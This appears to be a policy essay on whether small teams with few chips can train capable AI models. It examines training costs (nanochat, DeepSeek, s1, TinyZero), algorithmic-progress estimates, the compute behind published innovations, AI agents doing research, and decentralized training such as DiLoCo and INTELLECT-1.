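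Most of the saving comes from needing fewer processor-hours. OpenAI used 5,376 at $8 each, and Karpathy's January run used 24 at $3. Part of the reduction comes from faster hardware, since an H100 is more than twice as fast as the older processor. The rest comes from better training methods, more efficient software and cleaner data. The largest single improvement in early 2026 came when Karpathy switched to a collection of text that Nvidia had published, which cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. An AI agent that ran experiments on its own then found about 20 small changes. Fortune (2026) reported that these changes made training a larger model 11 per cent faster.

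The $73 covers one successful training run. It excludes the earlier experiments, Karpathy's time, and the work of the people who wrote the free software and assembled the text he used. But none of this stops the next person from downloading the script, renting the eight chips and getting the same result in an afternoon. So the people premise and the equipment premise are both true for a model of GPT-2's ability.

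But GPT-2's ability is low. A copy of the project's documentation hosted on Mintlify compares the finished model to a "kindergartener". The January run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 230,000 times less than the European threshold of 10^25.

A somewhat larger budget buys a noticeably better model. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes a project he wrote in the evenings and debugged on a gaming graphics card. He then rented eight Nvidia B200 chips for 43 hours and trained a model with 3.8 billion weights. It scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.310 for an earlier nanochat model that cost about the same. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, the run took roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, still less than 1/6,000 of the European threshold.

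### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. Both came close to the best American models on many tests. Newspapers reported that the company had spent less than $6 million, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many people took this as proof that frontier AI no longer needed much hardware.

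The figure comes from DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, which lists 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. Nearly all of this time went into pre-training, which took about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

The reported number of hours is plausible. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which means it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its top 16-bit speed, which is normal for a well-run cluster. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*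 (Josephson, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, needed 30.84 million hours on H100s. DeepSeek's final run therefore used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours, and no hidden cluster is needed to explain that figure.

The $5.576 million covers only part of the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and it counts the chips at a rental rate rather than their purchase price. At an assumed $30,000 each, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million, before buildings, networking and power.

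DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. It started with V3 and trained it to reason using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. A first version, R1-Zero, took 101,000 H800-hours. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16 per cent to above 70. R1 itself took another 41,000 hours, and preparing its data took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total was $294,000. This excludes the cost of training V3, which was nearly twenty times as much. DeepSeek also disclosed that it owned older A100 chips, which the US had barred from sale to China in 2022, and had used them for preparatory experiments on smaller models.

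In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them the weaker H20, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, and outsiders cannot check them. The gap between $1.6 billion and $5.6 million does not show that DeepSeek lied, because the servers last for years and are used to serve customers and run many experiments as well as for one training run. But the higher figure is the better guide to what a newcomer would need to repeat the whole effort, including the failed experiments.

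Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 roughly fit the existing trend in costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his company's model of mid-2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months old at a lower cost, though the difference was smaller than people were claiming. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But costs falling several-fold a year, as the estimates below describe, would produce about the same result.

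DeepSeek's V3 report names about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff, and SemiAnalysis put the company's workforce at about 150. That is far fewer people than Google or Meta employs, and few enough to fit in one office. But it is still a large group of specialists on one payroll, with a known address, in a country whose government could order them to stop.

DeepSeek poses a bigger problem for compute thresholds than for hardware controls in general. V3 took about a third of the compute at which the European rules begin, so its developer would have had no automatic duties under them. The cluster's chips drew about 1.4 megawatts, far less than the 22 megawatts of a 10^26 FLOP run. The US limit on renting chips abroad would not prevent a run like V3's either, because 750 H100s could do the same number of chip-hours in about five months. But a state could still have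 found the supplier of 2,048 advanced chips, and DeepSeek bought its H800s openly, before the US banned their sale in October 2023.

### s1 and TinyZero

Some of the cheapest results in AI come from training that takes minutes. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, made a reasoning model called s1. They collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly written. They recorded the reasoning and answer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave for each one. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, to imitate these examples.

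The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and Muennighoff said renting the chips would cost about $20. To make the model think for longer, the team had the software add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, and the model often went on to find a mistake in its own reasoning. On AIME 2024, s1 solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 27 per cent for the original Qwen model and 45 per cent for o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, s1 scored 60 per cent and o1-preview 73 per cent.

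Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave about the same scores as training on 1,000. The obvious explanation, which the team also favoured, is that Qwen had already learned to reason during pre-training and the 1,000 examples taught it when to use that ability.

Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the model with 32 billion weights was trained on all of them, its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. The s1 team's seven H100-hours, at 40 per cent of full speed, come to about 10^19 FLOP, or about one part in 350,000 of the compute used to train its model. That fraction leaves out the training of the teacher model, which Google had paid for.

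In January 2025, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on small Qwen models. Their project, TinyZero, did not train on a teacher model's answers. They used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can generate these puzzles and check the answers, so the team needed no human examples. A model with 3 billion weights began by guessing, then learned during training to test possible solutions and go back when one failed. Pan's team put the cost at under $30. At $3 an hour, $30 pays for ten hours on one H100.

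How well the method worked depended on how good the model was at the start. A version with 0.5 billion weights never learned to search and only guessed. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford later gave the same Countdown training to two models of equal size, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The Qwen model reached about 60 per cent accuracy and the Llama model about 30. The researchers found that Qwen already tended to check its steps and backtrack before the training, and that Llama caught up once they had shown it examples of this behaviour.

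DeepSeek ran a similar comparison at a larger scale. It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, which brought it to 47 per cent on AIME 2024. It trained another copy to imitate answers that R1 had written, which brought it to 73 per cent. For a small developer, training on a strong model's answers worked much better than repeating the method that had produced that model.

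These projects confirm the people premise for an important kind of work, because a few students can give an existing model a new skill in a day. They are poor evidence for the equipment premise. Alibaba needed a large cluster to train Qwen, and a state that had restricted that cluster could have prevented s1 and TinyZero too. It cannot do so now, because anyone can download Qwen2.5 and thousands of people already have. The copying premise explains why adding the skill is cheap. How good the cheapest models can be therefore depends largely on which models large companies choose to publish and how far those lag behind the hosted ones.

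### How quickly the required compute falls

A small team could also wait until better methods bring a strong model within its budget. Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At a rate of 3, a result that takes 9 units of compute today will take 3 next year and 1 the year after. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | What it measures |
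|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3 times | Accuracy in predicting text, for models from 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI (December 2025) | About 6 times, with a wide range | Capability of more recent models |
| Aaron Scher (2025) | 16 to 60 times | How soon later developers match a score that a frontier model reached first |

Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language models and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

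Scher instead looked for the least compute anyone had used to reach a given score at successive dates. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, and he presented the result as a quick analysis that might contain serious errors. His figures include everything that helps a later developer catch up, including data written by stronger models and training aimed at the test itself. Some of that help disappears if no stronger model exists or if its owner keeps it closed. His estimate of how fast the required compute falls may therefore be reasonable for teams copying the leading models but too high for a team that has to work alone.

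In the nanochat comparison, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper and faster hardware, so this comparison suggests that methods alone improved more slowly than even the lowest estimate in the table. Karpathy believes his figure understates what is possible, and his later runs support him, but they would have to become far cheaper to bring the average up to a factor of 6 a year.

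### Eight chips and 10^25 FLOP

Suppose that a dangerous ability today requires a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and that someone has eight H100s for thirty days. At 40 per cent of full speed, the eight chips do about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP in the month. The rent, at $3 an hour for each chip, comes to about $17,000. The machine falls short by a factor of about 1,200. If the required compute shrinks by a factor g every year, the number of years until the machine is sufficient is

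years = ln(1,200) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A well-funded company could rent 800 chips for the same month at about $1.7 million, and it would fall short only by a factor of 12.

| Yearly rate of progress | Wait with 8 H100s | Wait with 800 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 | 4.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 | 2.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

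The assumed speed is reasonable, since Karpathy's January run reached nearly half of the chips' top speed. The assumption that progress will continue at the same rate and apply equally to small machines is much less certain.

Josephson, then a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, distinguished improvements that save compute at every scale from those that help only large runs and may even make small models worse. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs, so it had little value when researchers tested it on the small models of 2019 but became important later. When he and his colleagues tried several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, three that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times more efficient. He puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at 10 to 50 times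 or more, but only with plenty of compute. He estimates that perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain came from improvements that depend on scale.

His experiments used one small model and judged it only by how well it predicted text, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached a similar view later in 2025. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, even after adding others from the literature. Most of the rest came from replacing older networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. If that is right, the rates in the table overstate what eight chips will gain, and the slow fall in nanochat's costs is unsurprising.

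Model size may be another obstacle. At the usual ratio of training text to weights, 8 × 10^21 FLOP trains a model of about 8 billion weights. Better methods would have to give that model an ability that now requires a much larger one. This may be possible for a narrow skill such as mathematics, where small models have improved quickly. It looks harder for an ability that depends on many facts, because a small model can store fewer of them. A benchmark score can hide this difference, since two models may answer the test questions equally well while one stores far fewer facts about everything else.

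Other factors shorten the wait. Running the eight chips for a year instead of a month provides twelve times the compute, which saves 2.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year. Chips are also getting faster and cheaper. The calculation assumes that the builder starts from scratch, but someone who starts from an open-weight model may need only a small fraction of the compute, as the s1 team did.

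### Absolute capability and distance from the frontier

Frontier developers also benefit from better methods, and at the recent pace of growth, the compute in the largest training runs quadruples each year. Suppose one of these developers trains a model with 10^25 FLOP today. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the eight-chip machine can match that model after four years. By then the frontier developer is using 256 times as much compute, and its advantage over the small machine has grown from 1,200-fold to about 300,000-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress does not affect this gap, because it multiplies both sides' effective compute equally. The gap would stop growing only if frontier developers stopped enlarging their training runs, which limits on money or electricity might eventually force them to do.

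Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences of cheaper training in a 2023 paper. An "access effect" lets more people train a model of a given ability each year. A "performance effect" gives everyone a better model for the same money, so the largest spenders usually reach a new ability first. They concluded that governments should watch the largest developers for early warning and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences against it.

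Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. A military contest depends mostly on which side has the better system, so a rival whose models are four years behind may not be much of a threat. Software security is partly similar, because a company with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them, provided its customers install the fixes. But a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would remain just as dangerous after better models existed, unless people had used those models to produce vaccines, detect outbreaks or control the sale of materials.

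In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, judges a model's danger by its absolute capability. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. Under this definition, a lead over small developers gives no lasting protection. He expects continued algorithmic progress to first force a state to lower its compute threshold, and later to let people build such a model on clusters too small for the state to monitor. He suggests that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to build one.

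GPT-2 shows why the definition needs to specify a level of danger. In 2019 its maker thought the largest version too risky to publish, and today anyone can build an equivalent for about $50 with no visible harm. Either the ability was never very dangerous or society adapted to it. Barnett accepts that nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do, or at what point small clusters become a serious risk, and he concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could respond to the same uncertainty by asking for evidence of danger before the state restricts anything. But restricting too early is easier to undo than restricting too late, because a government can repeal a restriction but cannot take back a method that everybody knows.

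Several years may be useful to a state that wants to delay an ability or have warning of it. A permanent ban is harder because the compute threshold would have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a threshold meant to keep today's 10^25 FLOP models out of reach would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, half of what DeepSeek used for V3. After four years, it would have to drop to roughly what eight H100s can do in a month. Barnett therefore thinks that a government that wants to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

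## Whether new AI methods can be found on a few chips

Karpathy, the s1 team and the TinyZero team all used methods that other people had published. The inventors of those methods had to run experiments to find them. If such experiments need a large cluster, a limit on hardware slows algorithmic progress as well as training. If eight chips are enough, a small hidden group could keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model requires.

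### The compute behind 36 innovations

The most direct evidence comes from an earlier MIRI study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including some inherited from earlier versions of these models. He chose the two models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total compute used to train all the models in its experiments. He also estimated the top speed of the hardware from the number and type of chips.

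He needed both measures because some innovations take very little calculation but many chips at once. The table gives five of his cases. The figures in its last column rest on the same assumption as before, that the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware used, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Relates all the words in a text to one another at once | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
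| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips for a full test |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces traffic between a chip's fast and slow memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2 days |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses what a model stores about earlier text | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not known | 18 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not known | 3.8 years |

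Before the transformer, the leading neural networks for language processed text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the previous one. The transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares every word with the others in parallel and so suits chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Its inventors at Google trained each model on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

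FlashAttention speeds up that comparison. Attention produces a large grid of numbers, and a chip can spend more time moving the grid in and out of its main memory than calculating. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. The result is mathematically the same, so nobody had to train a large model to check that it did no harm. ZeRO does not need long training runs either, but it solves a problem that only appears on a big cluster.

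Barnett asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a compute cap. He found that limiting researchers to either the total compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thought that US chip controls would do little to slow such progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

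Barnett's full list makes the result look less favourable to small teams. The innovations that fit under the caps are mostly the older ones. All eight that he dates to 2024 used more compute than training GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. He also had no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most compute. The result for eight H100s is therefore based on the other 23, of which 14 fit within the limit.

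Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow research, although it would still be far below what frontier developers use for training.

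The amount of compute researchers used is also a poor guide to how much they needed. A company with a large cluster has little reason to conserve compute, and Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of improvement. But he counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale and innovations that closed companies kept to themselves. If a team tries ten ideas for each one that works, and each idea takes the same amount of compute, finding the transformer would take eight H100s a day and a half, while finding multi-head latent attention would take them 15 years.

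### Gains that grow with scale

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. To compare the value of innovations, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. A gain is scale-independent if it stays roughly constant as training runs grow, and scale-dependent if it rises.

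In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute the transformer saves by training it alongside an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the gain from early transformers was about 350-fold.

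Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules that favoured bigger models. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that the model and the text should grow at the same rate. At 2023 levels of compute, this correction gave a further 3.7-fold gain. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues included gave a combined gain of only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally.

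Barnett's figures put the Chinchilla experiments at about 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than a year, while the transformer experiments would take the same machine an afternoon. The transformer was the most valuable innovation of the period and one of those that took the least compute to find, which is the best evidence in this literature that a small team can find important new methods.

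However, a small team would have gained much less from it than a large company. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent each time compute roughly quadruples. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 1,200 times as much compute as a month on eight H100s, or about five quadruplings. If the trend holds that far, the larger run gets about 11.5 times as much benefit from the same idea (1.63^5).

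Whether it holds is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, since its largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. An earlier statistical study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the lowest of the yearly estimates, tested for gains of this kind in historical data and found them negligible. But historical data are poorly suited to the test, because better methods and bigger training runs arrived together. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments avoid that problem, though only for very small models.

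Better training data could be a more promising route for a team with few chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, training was 12 times more efficient with the newest text than with the oldest, but only 3.7 times more efficient with the newest design than with the oldest. Their comparison of all 49 combinations used about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for each, which eight H100s could finish in about 13 hours, not counting the runs needed to tune the settings.

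Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the collections they compared were also drawn from the same web crawl, and nobody can refine a fixed stock of text forever. They think the main achievement of work on model design was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that never occur in small runs. If so, their experiments could not have measured most of the value of that work.

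### Testing a method on small models

A small team also has to recognise a good idea when it has one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, give the detailed results of the experiments that Josephson summarised. They trained two small versions of GPT-2 with and without several known improvements. In the table, a figure above 1 means the method saved compute, and a figure below 1 means it used extra compute.

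| Method | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention shows how a small test can mislead. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. In a short text, the model loses information and saves little work, but in a very long one, the saving can determine whether training is affordable. On a smaller model, sparse attention needed about twice as many training steps as ordinary attention to reach a given accuracy. A team with no larger model to test would probably have abandoned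 it.

These experiments compared only two model sizes, stopped training early, and assumed that every training step takes the same amount of compute, which ignores the compute that sparse attention saves. The two methods that did badly on the small model were still no better than the ordinary method on the larger one. The gains that Sanderson and colleagues call independent of compute shrank as the model grew, so they are less distinct from compute-dependent gains than the terms suggest.

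A careful team could test an idea at several small sizes and project the trend upward, as large developers do, but even large developers sometimes get these projections wrong. Later researchers traced the errors in Kaplan's rules partly to the small size of his models, and it took the much larger Chinchilla experiments to correct them. Epoch AI makes the same point, quoting Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

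A team with only the smallest model used in TinyZero might have wrongly concluded that the method did not work, but Pan's team could download a larger one. Open-weight models let researchers test new training methods on networks far bigger than they could build themselves. Barnett's list and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover only pre-training, so neither measures how much a small team can discover this way.

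For a secret team starting from scratch, the most accessible improvements are those that help at every model size, but their combined gain may be modest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested on a small model, including the transformer itself, the gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some changes evidently do the same job as others.

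The team could also read what others publish. All 36 innovations on Barnett's list were public, and a hidden group could have used every one of them without running the original experiments. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may increasingly keep new methods secret, which would slow everyone else down. But secrecy often gives only a short lead, because others have a better idea of where to look once they know something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release.

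Research on eight chips is therefore a smaller problem for a state that wants to keep a rival from the frontier than for one that wants to stop small groups from building a model of fixed ability. The rival still needs a large cluster to benefit fully from a scale-dependent method, wherever it was invented. But small groups benefit from every improvement that works at their own size, and a cap on chips would not stop other people from finding and publishing such improvements.

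### AI agents as researchers

A small team could be held back more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of chips, but AI may ease that shortage. An AI agent is a model that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours or days with little help. If agents can do research, a handful of people could run a programme that once needed hundreds.

The companies that build agents report rapid progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking Claude's code has become the bottleneck because people still do it. The Decoder reports that in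 one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Anthropic's estimates of the current effect are smaller. According to gentic.news, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

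Both could be true. If agents make 60 per cent of a researcher's work four times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. The poll may also be unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

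An independent test shows more clearly which work agents can take over. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

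The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the same faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

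Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

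Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including speeding up the training of a model like GPT-2. A small team could use agents for this kind of work, such as making a calculation faster without changing its result or choosing better training text. Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could have made many of the past improvements in data just by trying different selections and measuring the results. But an agent that tests everything on small models will favour changes that help small models, so it may discard a method like sparse attention, as a person relying on the same tests would.

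Agents also cannot replace the hardware needed to use what they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms make a model more capable only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden large improvement in algorithms would have little effect until someone built a bigger cluster.

Agents also need compute of their own. In the second run, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. At that rate, one agent project would cost about half a million dollars a year, enough to rent about twenty H100s for that year at $3 an hour each. A team with eight chips could easily spend more on agents than on experiments, though the price of using a model includes the provider's profit and may fall.

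If a team that wants to stay hidden runs its agents on a hosted model, the provider has a record of the use and can refuse to help with AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The team can instead run an open-weight model on its own chips, but that leaves fewer chips for experiments. As agents improve, a secret programme may need fewer people and more hardware, which would strengthen the premise that a small team is enough and weaken the premise that a few chips are enough.

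## Training a model over the internet

People who each own a few chips could also pool them to train one model over ordinary internet connections. If thousands did, they might collect a great deal of compute without a large building or a single company for a government to regulate. Two public projects, INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and Covenant-72B in 2026, have trained models this way, though with far less compute than frontier companies use.

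### Why the chips usually share a building

In a normal training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. After every batch, each group calculates its own adjustment to the weights. The groups then average these adjustments and apply the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update one another several times a second.

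Each time the machines training a model exchange updates, they send about as many numbers as the model has weights. Inside a data centre, special cables carry up to 3,200 gigabits a second between machines, while the INTELLECT-1 team had between 0.5 and 4 gigabits a second between its sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a household connection uploading 60 megabits a second would take about eight days to send and receive one update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

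### DiLoCo

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method in which the sites exchange results much less often.

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which shows how far and in what direction its copy has moved.
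4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and all start again from the result.

With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (old weights − that site's new weights)

DiLoCo adds momentum to the update, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the next. Without momentum, subtracting Δ from the old weights would average the copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports that momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

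If the sites exchange results every 500 steps, they need about one five-hundredth of the communication that exchanging them after every step would take, and the original experiments found only a small loss of quality. But the copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extends that trend to 10,000 sites, which would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result, though nobody has tested the method with that many sites.

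Developers can also make each message smaller. The INTELLECT-1 team exchanged results every 100 steps and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. Covenant-72B's participants sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and saved the rest for later rounds.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier run, which the start-up Prime Intellect organised. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later one, which came from the company Covenant AI. The compute figure for Covenant-72B follows from the model's size and the amount of training text.

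| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Trained October to November 2024 | Report published March 2026 |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Participants | 30 providers, approved in advance | At least 70, open to anyone with the hardware |
| Hardware at one time | Up to 112 H100s | 17 participants on average, each expected to have at least eight B200s |
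| Share of time spent training rather than communicating | 83 per cent worldwide, 96 per cent within the United States | About 94 per cent |

INTELLECT-1's training used chips in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run began with four servers and grew to fourteen as providers joined. It could continue when servers left one at a time, but when four of twelve disappeared together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The run used so little compute that eight H100s in one room, at 40 per cent of full speed, could have done the same calculation in about seven months.

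INTELLECT-1 was somewhat worse than an ordinary model of its size. It scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores 25. Meta's original LLaMA models of early 2023, trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1 with 7 billion weights and 46.9 with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72 and the smaller LLaMA 78. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that INTELLECT-1 lagged behind the best models of the time, which had trained on about ten times as much text.

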